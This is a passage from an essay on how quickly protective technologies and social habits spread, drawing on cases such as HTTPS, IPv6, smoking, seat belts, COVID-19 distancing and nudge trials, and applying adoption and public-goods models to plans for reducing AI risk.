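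That's roughly four years, about as long as it takes to go from 40 to 80 percent in the Bass model with typical values of p and q. The comparison is loose, because page loads give popular sites more weight. Still, a free product and a public penalty for going without it seem to have made a neglected security measure spread as fast as an ordinary successful product, but no faster. The founders of Let's Encrypt had been working on it since 2012, so the whole effort took nearly eight years.

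IPv6 is a newer addressing system for the internet. Engineers published the first specification in 1995 because the old system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion addresses and would run out. The central pool ran out in 2011. Even so, fewer than 1 percent of Google's users reached it over IPv6 in early 2012, and the share was still just under half in 2025, thirty years after the specification.

A network that installed IPv6 early gained very little. Most of the internet still used IPv4, and the two systems can't communicate directly, so the network had to keep running the old one as well. Economists would call this a network externality. Hauser and colleagues use the example of the fax machine, which is worth more to its owner as more people get one. Engineers had also found ways for many devices to share one IPv4 address, which made switching much less urgent. The networks that did move early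 were often mobile carriers that were growing fast and couldn't get enough IPv4 addresses.

Unlike IPv6, HTTPS protects a site's visitors even if no other site uses it. Yet in its first twenty years it spread slowly. It spread quickly only after Let's Encrypt made certificates free and Chrome gave site owners reason to worry about losing visitors. A browser maker could do this because people visit every site through a browser. Nobody had comparable power over the thousands of companies that run networks. Apple came closest in 2016, when it required iPhone apps to work on IPv6-only networks, but this prepared the apps without requiring any network to switch.

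A protective tool will spread faster if it's useful to its first user, costs almost nothing to install, and is backed by a gatekeeper that can make refusing it unpleasant. A tool for checking the source of online images might spread the way HTTPS did if the major browsers displayed the result, but it would spread more like IPv6 if readers saw nothing useful until most cameras and publishers supported it.

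### Do the cautious or the bold set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI itself to spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier research, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Few used more complex methods, and none used anything like a modern language model.

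Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for slow adoption. They describe a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results had partly relied on the doctor's own diagnosis. It is sensible for hospitals to wait for better evidence about such a tool, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce the wait.

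Safety also slowed the development of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades. The cars had to learn on real roads, where people might get hurt, so each round of testing could be only somewhat larger than the last. A chess program, by contrast, can learn by playing itself millions of times in a few hours.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, and its publisher, the AI Futures Project, replied that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. On this view, the average institution's caution doesn't slow it much. A hospital may spend years approving a diagnostic system while some of its doctors already ask a chatbot about difficult cases. If bold firms prosper, their cautious competitors have to follow or lose business.

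AI companies are the most important bold adopters. METR estimates that AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, which suggests that AI is already changing how quickly these companies work, regardless of how quickly hospitals adopt it. But Esposito and Zhang found no sign through early 2026 that employment had changed differently in the industries most exposed to language models than in other industries. They note that this result is consistent with AI's effects spreading over about seven years, but also with AI having no effect on payrolls.

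*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats the speed of technical progress and the speed of economic change as separate disagreements, so a person can expect very capable AI soon and still expect most of the economy to change slowly. The paper lists factories, regulation, the cost of reorganizing firms, and political opposition among the possible causes of delay.

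A mix of a few bold adopters and many cautious ones is about the worst case for a broad-adoption plan, because attackers are among the bold and most of the organizations that need defending are among the cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that nearly every hospital and power company will adopt AI slowly, while Alexander is right that a few laboratories and criminal groups will adopt it quickly. The defenders would then still be late. A plan avoids this problem only if a handful of bold defenders can protect everyone else.

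### Does AI speed up protective tools?

AI might shorten the wait by helping to build the defenses. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues for speeding up certain applications. Some would help people anticipate problems, such as AI forecasters and fact-checkers. Others would help groups cooperate, for instance by negotiating on their behalf or checking compliance with a treaty. A third set would address particular dangers, for example by automating AI safety research or screening orders for material that could be used to make a virus.

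Forethought concedes that a special effort is unlikely to bring an important application forward by decades. Companies will build profitable applications soon after they become possible, so a special effort might gain only weeks or months. For less profitable or less obvious applications, it might gain many months or even years.

A few months could still matter because they can change the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose that AI able to help design a dangerous virus will exist in 18 months, and that a good AI system for screening DNA orders would normally follow four months later. Finishing the screening system six months sooner would make it available two months before the dangerous AI. Forethought adds that people can usually speed up such a system without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require many developers to agree.

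The argument is strongest when only a few users need to adopt a tool. If a small number of companies make most synthetic DNA, two months might be enough for them to start screening. The argument is much weaker for a tool that the public has to use, because a tool spreading at the typical rate would reach only about half of 1 percent of its eventual users in two months. Even if a defensive tool became available before a dangerous capability, a criminal could still use that capability before the whole country had adopted the defense.

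Forethought recognizes that the technology often won't be the bottleneck. Its list of non-AI barriers includes:

- awkward interfaces, which developers could fix by building a more accessible version of a tool that already exists
- weak demand, which might call for a trusted brand or for preparing important institutions to adopt the tool quickly
- missing complementary technology, such as privacy protections without which some organizations would refuse to use the tool.

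Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also discusses how the work might be wasted. Companies may fill a gap anyway, although this could take a year or two. Better AI may later make the work trivial to reproduce, or make it obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. The appendices therefore suggest concentrating on tools the market neglects and on work that AI will be slow to automate. That's good advice about where extra effort makes a difference, but the market often neglects a tool because few people want it, so the tools that most need extra effort will tend to spread slowest afterward.

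Software development offers a direct test of how much of an AI speed-up reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It used records of their AI use to compare the activity of developers who adopted AI tools with that of similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised activity, measured in saved changes, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent.

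AI tools have increased software production much more than software use. MIT Sloan reports that developers with AI tools started 50 percent more projects and made 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps across four major app marketplaces, but no rise in total usage.

They attribute the loss to steps that people still have to do, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which is low and means that one can't easily replace the other. For example, if the standard economic formula for combining two inputs applies and both matter equally at the start, adding 180 percent more AI effort with the same human effort raises output by 24 percent. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 percent.

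The study dates from May 2026, and AI may since have taken over some of the human steps. New apps may also need more time to find users. But a broad-adoption plan needs usage to rise, and the study found zero effect on usage. People have limited attention, so a surge of new apps probably makes it harder for any one of them to get noticed, including a useful safety tool.

AI could help more where adoption is technical work. Let's Encrypt gained a lot by having software renew certificates that people used to forget about. An AI agent could similarly handle chores that are too irregular for ordinary software, such as moving a small charity off an unsupported email server. Applying security updates is partly this kind of work. But somebody at the charity would have to trust the agent with the password, so the second item on Forethought's list still applies.

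### Popular products are a biased sample

Nearly all the speeds above come from technologies that succeeded. Electricity, the PC, the internet and generative AI are famous because people wanted them, and researchers can estimate p and q properly only for products that sold. *The Law of Attrition*, about online health programs, quotes Rogers's complaint that "We know too much about innovation successes and not enough about innovation failures." Researchers who helped build a health program often don't expect people to reject it. Researchers who record high dropout rates may have trouble publishing them.

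Even the best-known failure is hard to interpret. August Dvorak designed a new keyboard layout in 1932, and it never caught on. Langrené and colleagues present it as a more efficient design that lost to the familiar QWERTY layout. If so, a better tool can fail for ninety years because everyone has already learned the old one. But Hauser and colleagues cite later research that found the new layout never offered users much advantage, in which case typists were reasonable to stay with QWERTY.

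Most safety tools require effort now to protect against something that may never happen to the person making the effort, so their p and q are probably below average. Nobody has good estimates of either number, but halving both doubles every wait in the Bass model, so that reaching half of the eventual adopters takes 13 years and reaching 90 percent takes more than 23. HTTPS is a better guide to how such tools spread than ChatGPT is, because few site owners wanted it either, and it took a free service and a browser warning to persuade them.

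## How fast do habits and social norms change?

A site owner who switched to HTTPS had to act once and could then leave the work to software. Many broad-adoption plans require something harder, such as getting people to keep checking who is calling before they send money, or to disapprove of anyone who helps build superintelligence.

Americans have changed their habits at very different speeds. Smoking took 60 years to become uncommon. Seat-belt use took 25 years to go from rare to normal after the first state required it. In spring 2020, visits to shops, restaurants and other businesses fell by 60 percent in about six weeks.

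### Smoking

In 1965, 42.4 percent of American adults smoked cigarettes. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026) cites official survey figures of 9.9 percent for 2024 and, provisionally, 9.1 percent for 2025. Over those 60 years, the rate fell by an average of a little over half a percentage point a year.

The US Surgeon General began reporting on the dangers of smoking in the 1960s, but strong policies against it came a generation later. Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of Tobacco Regulation* (2022) dates the big jump in cigarette taxes and smoking restrictions to the late 1990s. No state had a comprehensive smoke-free law in 2000, and 26 had one by the end of 2014, according to *Stuck in Neutral*. The inflation-adjusted price of a pack of cigarettes rose from $1.75 in 1993 to $6.60 in 2019.

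*The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* (Levy, Yuan and Li, 2018) uses a simulation to separate the effects of these policies. It estimates that tobacco policies introduced since 1993 had cut smoking among men by 34.8 percent by 2017. Higher prices alone accounted for a 24.5 percent cut, smoke-free laws for 4.0 percent and media campaigns for 0.6 percent.

The split depends partly on what the modelers assumed about each policy. The simulation also starts almost thirty years after the Surgeon General's first report, so the tiny figure for media campaigns covers advertisements that mostly repeated what was already public. That information may have had a much larger effect when it was new. It certainly changed what smokers want, since more than two-thirds now say they want to quit. Most need several attempts because nicotine is addictive.

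Price increases also reduce smoking slowly. A related model, the *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model*, assumes that a 10 percent price rise cuts smoking by 6 percent among people aged 14 to 17, but only 1 percent among those aged 35 to 64. Nearly all adult smokers started as teenagers. Much of a tax's effect therefore comes from keeping young people from starting, which takes decades to show up in the adult smoking rate.

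Economists still disagree about how much policy contributed to the decline in smoking. In *Directions in the Economics of Smoking*, DeCicca, Kenkel and colleagues (2017) called the research mixed on whether policies caused the decline or were just part of a more general trend. Three of them later reviewed the field in *The Economics of Tobacco Regulation* and still found substantial debate.

Some of the recent decline in smoking also came from people switching to e-cigarettes. Between 2017 and 2023, the number of adults who smoked only cigarettes fell by about 6.8 million, while the number who used only e-cigarettes rose by 7.2 million, according to the American Hospital Association's *Adult smoking hits 60-year low*. E-cigarettes may well be less harmful, but a campaign against one AI product could likewise move users to a competitor that is no safer.

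### Seat belts

The evidence on seat belts is much cleaner, because states passed laws at different times and observers could stand at the roadside and count.

The US government required seat belts in all new cars from 1968. That year the National Safety Council ran a public service campaign called Buckle Up for Safety. A large share of the public remembered the campaign, but Nichols, Tippetts and colleagues (2010), in *Strategies to Increase Seat Belt Use*, say it had little or no effect. In 1979, observers in 19 cities found about 11 percent of drivers wearing a belt. The government then spent several years persuading companies and other organizations to encourage belt use, and by 1983 the figure was 14 percent.

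In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear seat belts. The same year, a federal rule required carmakers to install airbags or automatic belts unless state belt laws came to cover two-thirds of the population, which prompted many other states to pass belt laws. By the end of 1990, 37 states had laws in effect and belt use had reached almost 50 percent, after a seven-year rise slightly larger than the fall in smoking over sixty years.

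Dinh-Zarr, Sleet and colleagues pooled the studies of safety belt laws in *Reviews of Evidence Regarding Interventions to Increase the Use of Safety Belts* (2001). Many states at first had "secondary" laws, which let police ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason. "Primary" laws let police stop a driver just for being unbelted. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Safety Belts* summarizes the evidence on the difference between the two, and a companion summary covers extra patrols and checkpoints.

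| Measure | Change in observed belt use (percentage points) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity without enforcement | little or none | Nichols and colleagues |
| A law requiring belts | +33 | Dinh-Zarr and colleagues |
| A primary law instead of a secondary one | +14 | The Community Guide |
| Extra patrols and checkpoints | +16 | The Community Guide |
| Raising the fine from $25 to $60 | +3 to 4 | Nichols and colleagues |

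Passing a law did far more than raising the fine, and enforcement mattered about as much as the law's wording. This ranking is informative, but the numbers can't simply be added together, because they come from different states and years and the effect of a burst of patrols fades between campaigns.

Publicity helped when it told drivers about enforcement. In 1993 North Carolina launched its Click It or Ticket campaign, spending about $600,000 on advertising, setting up 6,000 checkpoints and issuing nearly 60,000 tickets for not wearing a seat belt. Belt use rose by 16 percentage points. But Nichols and colleagues found no significant link between a state's media spending and its belt use. States with low use tended to spend more on advertising and write fewer tickets.

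*Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, found that 91.3 percent of drivers and front-seat passengers wore belts by 2025. In states with a secondary law or no adult law, the figure was 88.7 percent. Most people there now buckle up despite little risk of a ticket, so habit or social expectation probably explains much of their belt use. Public opinion also changed. Opponents of the first laws commonly argued that they violated personal freedom, and four states repealed theirs in the 1980s, but later surveys found 86 percent support for such laws.

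With seat belts, the law came first and the norm followed. That's encouraging for anyone who can get a law passed, because they don't have to persuade most people beforehand. But the first state law requiring people to wear seat belts came 16 years after every new car had them, and the timeline for a plan that relies on legislation has to include that kind of delay.

### The first months of COVID-19

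*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used phone location data to track customer visits to 2.25 million US businesses. Visits fell by 60 percent between the start of March 2020 and the week of April 12.

To find out how much of the drop in visits came from government orders, they compared businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. The Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island had a stay-at-home order, for example, while neighboring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa didn't. Visits fell sharply on both sides of such borders, and legal orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point drop.

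Fear of infection seems to explain much more of the drop in customer visits than government orders do. Visits began falling before most orders took effect, and they fell further in areas where more people had died. Customers also moved from crowded stores to quieter ones. When governments lifted their orders, visits recovered by only about 5 percent.

This comparison misses anything that affected both sides of a border equally, such as national warnings, so governments may have contributed more than 7 points by convincing people that the danger was real. Goolsbee and Syverson also mention an analysis of employment data that attributed 60 percent of the drop in jobs to state distancing policies, although it couldn't rule out that the drop had started earlier. Even so, people clearly would have changed their behavior without the orders.

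People could see the danger in daily death counts, sometimes for their own county, and they knew what to do about it. Staying home required no equipment or training, and it protected the person who did it from the first day, regardless of what others did. The orders then closed many of the places where less worried people might have gone.

But the change didn't last even until vaccines were available. The share of people staying home except for essential activities or exercise fell from 80 percent in April to 41 percent in November, according to a University of Washington summary of survey research by Crane and colleagues. The share avoiding close contact with people outside their household fell from 64 to 38 percent, while mask wearing rose from 39 to 89 percent. A score covering 16 protective behaviors dropped from 70 in early April to the high 50s in June and was 60.1 in late November,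 according to the American Medical Association's *Mask-wearing up, but public forgoes other COVID-19 mitigations*.

Public support for social distancing held up better than the practice itself. *Change Over Time in Public Support for Social Distancing* (2021) found that 89 percent of adults supported distancing in April and 79 percent in July, after which support was stable. People probably distanced less because isolation got harder every month, while wearing a mask didn't.

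This kind of alarm could help a plan that needs one quick action from everybody, such as installing an urgent update. If a plan needs months of demanding vigilance, it would have to finish before people got tired of it, or make the vigilance less demanding.

### Why a norm can change suddenly

During the pandemic, people had a reason to stay home even if nobody else did. Other actions are worthwhile only if others join in. An engineer who refuses to work on a superintelligence project may just lose their job, but a thousand engineers refusing together might stop it.

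The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a simple model of such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. In the Bass model everyone has the same tendency to imitate, but in Granovetter's model people have different thresholds, and those differences determine the outcome.

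Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. Another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one other person is rioting, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

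If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the original crowd as radicals and the new one as a demented troublemaker among solid citizens, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

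r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined.

Granovetter finds similar sensitivity in a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the riot stops growing at about four people. If it is 13, nearly everyone riots. Both crowds are equally willing on average, but the second has slightly more people with low thresholds, which is enough to keep the riot growing.

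This is why behavior can change suddenly without a large change in what people want, and why nobody can forecast such changes well. A forecaster would need to know how many people have each threshold, particularly the lowest ones, and ordinary opinion polls don't measure thresholds. Many people have probably never considered how many colleagues would have to resign before they resigned too. Thresholds can also change with the news.

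The model simplifies by assuming that people never talk beforehand. A real engineer could ask around, learn that fifty colleagues would leave if others did, and organize them, so a single missing person would matter less. Still, the model shows why the absence of a mass refusal to build superintelligence is weak evidence that engineers and the public are content. Strong support in a poll is similarly weak evidence that a refusal is about to start.

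### Does a committed quarter change everyone else?

Campaigners would like to know how large a minority they need. The most famous experimental answer is about 25 percent.

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Players saw only their own pair's choices, but every group soon settled on one name.

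The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up 21 percent of the total or less, and all five attempts failed. On average, only 6 percent of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and between 72 and 100 percent of players adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the attempt succeeded only in the group with one more confederate.

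Centola and colleagues explain the result with a model in which players choose whichever name would have earned the most in their last dozen or so rounds. Occasionally a player meets several confederates in a short time and switches to their name. If there are few confederates, the next partners use the old name and the player switches back. If there are enough, some converts meet each other or persuade others before they revert, and the new name takes over. For large populations, the model's tipping point is 24.3 percent confederates when players have about the same memory as those in the experiment, and higher when they have longer memories.

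This is good evidence that tipping points exist in real groups of people, which earlier research had mostly inferred from theory and case studies. It is much weaker evidence that the tipping point is 25 percent. The study had ten groups, and Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25 percent to be universal. Earlier estimates for other settings ranged from 10 to 40 percent.

The bigger problem for AI safety is that the players didn't care which name won. They lost nothing by switching, and the payments strongly rewarded agreeing with the next partner. When competitors delay a profitable AI product, a firm doesn't earn more by delaying too, and it may earn more by being the only one to release. Centola and colleagues also simulated players with a bias toward the old name and found that the minority had to be only slightly larger, but giving up a salary is a much bigger sacrifice than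 giving up a preferred name.

The confederates' commitment would also be hard to match, because they used the new name in every round. Signing the Statement on Superintelligence takes a minute, and even if everyone who signed it were American, they would make up only about 0.05 percent of the country's adults.

### How much do reminders and letters achieve?

A campaign without a law or a tipping point can still use softer methods that behavioral scientists call nudges, such as simpler forms, reminders, or letters describing what most of the neighbors do. Early published results were impressive, and hundreds of organizations adopted the approach.

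DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared those published results with 126 randomized trials run by two US nudge units, teams that test such methods for government agencies. The trials covered 23 million people and included unpublished ones. The average nudge raised the share of people doing the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in the academic journals and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

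DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap between the effects found in academic and government trials to selective publication, made worse by small samples. According to an earlier draft of their paper (2020), the typical academic trial had 484 people in each treatment group, compared with 10,006 in the government trials. With 484 people, a trial can reliably detect only an effect of about 6 points or more. If the true effect is 1 or 2 points, most small trials will find nothing significant, and the few that find a significant effect will have overestimated it by chance. DellaVigna and Linos estimate in the draft that a trial with no significant result had only about a 10 percent chance of being written up and published, so the overestimates were more likely to reach journals.

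Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges. Academics more often approached people in person, while the government units relied on letters and emails. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) also reports that findings were inconsistent across trials and that effects at scale were smaller than researchers had expected.

People who design plans are likely to make the same mistake. When DellaVigna and Linos asked for forecasts of the government results, the median guess was 4 percentage points, almost three times the true figure, though people who ran nudges for a living guessed 1.95 points.

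An increase of 1.4 points is still worth having when the letter costs almost nothing. It may also understate what nudges can do, because the government units could rarely change a default, which tends to have a larger effect. But it's far too little for a plan that needs most of society to change its behavior. An average nudge would raise the share of British businesses with a 14-day update policy from 34 percent to about 35. The typical seat-belt law raised belt use by more than twenty times as much. Selective publication could have inflated the belt studies too, but the national counts show a rise of about the same size.

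### What separates months from decades?

Of these changes, only the one in spring 2020 was fast enough to fit inside an adaptation buffer of four to ten months. People change within months when they think they could be hurt this week and know how to avoid it. A simple action with a clear personal benefit isn't sufficient. Seat belts were already in cars and protected the wearer, but after a decade of encouragement nearly nine in ten drivers still didn't wear them. A crash on any particular trip was unlikely, whereas in April 2020 the danger seemed to be in every shop.

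Without that sense of danger, change took years even with a law and visible enforcement, not counting the time it took to pass the law. It took decades when the habit was also pleasant or addictive and policy came late.

AI risk meets few of the conditions for a fast change. Installing updates comes closest, because the instruction is clear and the firm that follows it gets some of the protection. But the NCSC was only giving advice, and there was no fine for ignoring it. Social pressure is also weak, because a dentist's patients can't see whether the server is up to date in the way that people in a restaurant can see who is smoking.

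The norm against superintelligence faces more obstacles. No one can point to local deaths from a system that doesn't exist yet, and most people have no obvious action to take beyond signing a statement. Engineers could refuse to work on it, but they would be making a personal sacrifice that achieved little unless others joined them. Many people also find today's chatbots useful, so boycotting them would be more like quitting smoking than starting to wear a seat belt.

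A serious AI accident could change habits and norms quickly, as the first COVID-19 deaths did. An accident that came early and was limited in scale would help a plan against misuse. For a plan against loss of control, however, the first event frightening enough to change people's behavior might be the one the plan was supposed to prevent.

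## How many people have to change, and which ones?

A plan is more likely to meet its deadline if few people have to change their habits, because habits usually take years to change. Required coverage is the share of people or organizations that must change before a plan delivers its benefit. Some plans need nearly everyone to change, while others could work if only a single laboratory did.

How many people have to change depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compares three rules for providing public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contributed. Under the sum rule, contributions add up; under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets; and under the best-shot rule, the largest does. Many safety plans instead follow a threshold rule, where nothing happens until enough people contribute.

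Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates Hirshleifer's rules with a city under attack. If the strength of the city wall depends on the builders' total work, every builder helps. If attackers can climb over the lowest section, the laziest builder determines how safe the city is. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, one good team of builders is enough.

### A plan for each rule

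Installing security updates mostly follows the sum rule. A dental practice that installs a fix protects its own patients' records even if the practice next door does nothing. If a campaign persuades a tenth of small firms to update, it delivers roughly a tenth of the benefit, or somewhat less if criminals respond by attacking firms that haven't updated. Because such a plan has no minimum coverage, it can be worth doing even if it is late and incomplete.

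A mass refusal to build superintelligence is closer to a threshold case, in which refusals stop a project only if enough people join. Suppose 1,000 engineers have the necessary skills and a project needs 200 of them. The project can go ahead unless more than 80 percent of the engineers refuse. If 700 refuse, hiring may become slower and more expensive, but the project can still find enough engineers.

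The weakest-link rule applies to screening orders for synthetic DNA. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs only one supplier that doesn't check its orders, however careful the others are. *Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, complained that no country had made such screening mandatory. The weakest-link rule also applies to keeping a dangerous model out of circulation, since one developer can spoil the plan by publishing its model's parameters.

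Research on how to make AI systems safe could be a best-shot plan. If one laboratory finds a reliable method and publishes it, the others don't have to find it again. Competitors may even be willing to share. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists, says that some safety advances give little competitive advantage and compares them to the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange.

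But developers still have to use the method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them. So although discovering a method may be a best-shot problem, getting developers to adopt it is a weakest-link problem if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

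Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever has it, including easier ways of making dangerous technologies, and that a method that makes AI follow its user's wishes wouldn't remove that danger. Nielsen also argues that much alignment research speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities. If this is right, many other people would still need to act even after the best attempt at alignment.

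### Who has a reason to help?

People often let others pay for a public good, which economists call free riding. How much they do so depends on the rule. In Varian's model, each member of a group keeps adding effort until another unit would cost them more than it gains them. Let P(X) be the chance that the system works when total effort is X, v the value of a working system to each of n members, and c the cost of a unit of effort. Under the sum rule, members acting for themselves stop when

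v · P′(X) = c

where P′(X) is the extra chance of success from a little more effort. A planner who cared about everybody would continue until n · v · P′(X) = c.

For example, suppose there are 100 members, with v = 1, c = 0.1 and P(X) = 1 − e^(−X). Members acting for themselves stop contributing when the system works 90 percent of the time, while the planner would continue until it works 99.9 percent of the time. Free riding makes failure a hundred times more likely because each member ignores the benefit to the other 99.

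Under the weakest-link rule, anyone who does less than the others lowers the result for everyone, including themselves, so free riding is less tempting. If all members have the same costs and benefits, they can reach the ideal level of effort without a planner. But if one of the 100 members has a cost of 0.5 instead of 0.1, that member stops at a 50 percent chance of success, and nobody else gains by doing more. A larger group is more likely to include such a member, so a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows.

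The theory predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, where everyone can hope that somebody else will do the work. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory with people making real choices and found strong support for it.

AI safety has this problem because a company pays for its own safety measures while much of the benefit goes to others (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2025). Blomquist and colleagues also discuss "privileged groups", actors with enough resources and enough to gain that they will provide a public good whatever others do. A best-shot plan needs only one of these actors, for example a government willing to fund the research alone. But the paper warns that sharing some safety advances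 could also spread dangerous capabilities.

A weakest-link plan has to focus on the least willing or least able member. Giving more money to companies that already screen DNA orders carefully would achieve nothing if none of it reached the company that can't afford to screen. Varian's legal remedy is to set a standard of care and make anyone who falls below it pay for the damage when the system fails.

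### How much coverage stops an outbreak?

Vaccination is the best-known case in which a threshold has a formula. Let R0 be the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, that person infects only R0 × (1 − p) others. The outbreak shrinks if this number is below one, which requires

p > 1 − 1/R0

Herd immunity requires more than 67 percent of people to be immune to a disease with an R0 of 3, and about 93 percent for an R0 of 15. *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* gives 80 percent for an R0 of 5 and 95 percent for an R0 of 20, so the last few points of coverage matter most for the most contagious diseases.

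Because vaccines sometimes fail, *An open-data-driven agent-based model to simulate infectious disease outbreaks* gives the standard correction of dividing the threshold by the vaccine's effectiveness. According to *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage*, a measles vaccine that is 95 percent effective requires 88 percent coverage if R0 is 6, and almost 100 percent if R0 is 19.

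Roughly the same arithmetic applies to a computer worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, perhaps with an AI model choosing how to break into each one. Suppose each infected machine would infect three others, and a security update blocks the worm on nine out of ten machines that install it. Then 74 percent of machines need the update to stop the worm. If each infected machine would infect 15 others, the formula gives 104 percent, so the update can't stop the worm even if everyone installs it.

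If the update worked perfectly but protected only the 34 percent of British businesses with a 14-day update policy, each machine infected by a worm with an R0 of 3 would still infect about two others. The updated machines would be safe, but the outbreak would keep growing.

A plan can also reduce the coverage it needs. If network operators disconnected infected machines so quickly that R0 fell from 15 to 3, the threshold would drop from 93 to 67 percent. A relatively small number of operators would then have the same effect as persuading a quarter of all computer owners.

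These thresholds assume that anyone can infect anyone else with equal ease, but real contacts are uneven. If the unprotected hospitals all connect through the same supplier, a worm can spread among them even when national coverage is well above the threshold.

### What if everyone has to comply?

A plan that requires every party to comply is much harder to carry out than it sounds. If each of five parties independently has a 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. For twenty parties, it is 12 percent. To have a 90 percent chance that all twenty comply, each would need a 99.5 percent chance of complying.

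Real parties' decisions are correlated, because the parties face the same laws, read the same news, buy from the same suppliers and watch one another. Suppose there is an even chance that a government will pass a strict law, and that each party complies with probability 0.98 under the law and 0.82 without it. Each party's overall probability of complying is still 0.9, but the chance that all twenty comply is 34 percent, up from 12 percent if they decided independently, because failures tend to happen together when the law doesn't pass.

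In the extreme case, where all twenty always make the same choice, the chance that they all comply is 90 percent. But correlation doesn't help every kind of plan. Here are twenty parties that each do their part with probability 0.9:

| How many must do their part | Chance of success if they decide independently | Chance of success if they all move together |
|---|---|---|
| Any one (best shot) | over 99.9% | 90% |
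| 16 (threshold) | 96% | 90% |
| 19 (threshold) | 39% | 90% |
| All 20 (weakest link) | 12% | 90% |

Under the sum rule, an average of 18 parties do their part whether or not they move together. Moving together helps when the plan needs more parties than usually comply, and hurts when it needs fewer. DNA suppliers should therefore all face the same rule, while laboratories looking for an alignment method should try different approaches. If five laboratories each have a 20 percent chance of finding a method and their approaches are independent, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If they all depend on the same idea, the chance may be close to 20 percent.

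Competition can also make cheating more rewarding when everyone else complies. A DNA supplier that skips screening, for example, could attract the customers whom the others turn away. In that case, assuming that parties act independently overestimates the chance that all of them comply. If five parties each comply 90 percent of the time and no two ever fail at once, all five comply only 50 percent of the time. With twenty parties, the chance can fall to zero, since a different pair could cheat each time. Somebody judging a plan should therefore ask what each party would do if the others complied.

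### Protection that nobody has to remember

A plan can protect many more people than it requires to act. Public health researchers have used this difference for decades. In the early 1960s, William Haddon, a physician who worked on road safety, began calling a measure "active" if it required much action by individuals and "passive" if it required none. Haddon wrote in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* that health agencies had usually found passive measures to work much better than those needing the public's continued cooperation, so proven passive measures deserve priority.

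Electricity is Haddon's example of a hazard that engineers control almost entirely by passive means. Insulation, fuses and circuit breakers protect people who know nothing about them. Car manufacturers, by contrast, had long argued that safety was the driver's responsibility. Haddon thought this argument let the few executives who could change the cars' design avoid blame.

Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, compare purifying a city's water with telling everyone to boil their own. They also describe a test in which television messages encouraging seat belt use were shown many times to viewers of one of a town's two cable systems. A national version of the campaign would have cost about $7 million, but belt use didn't increase in the test.

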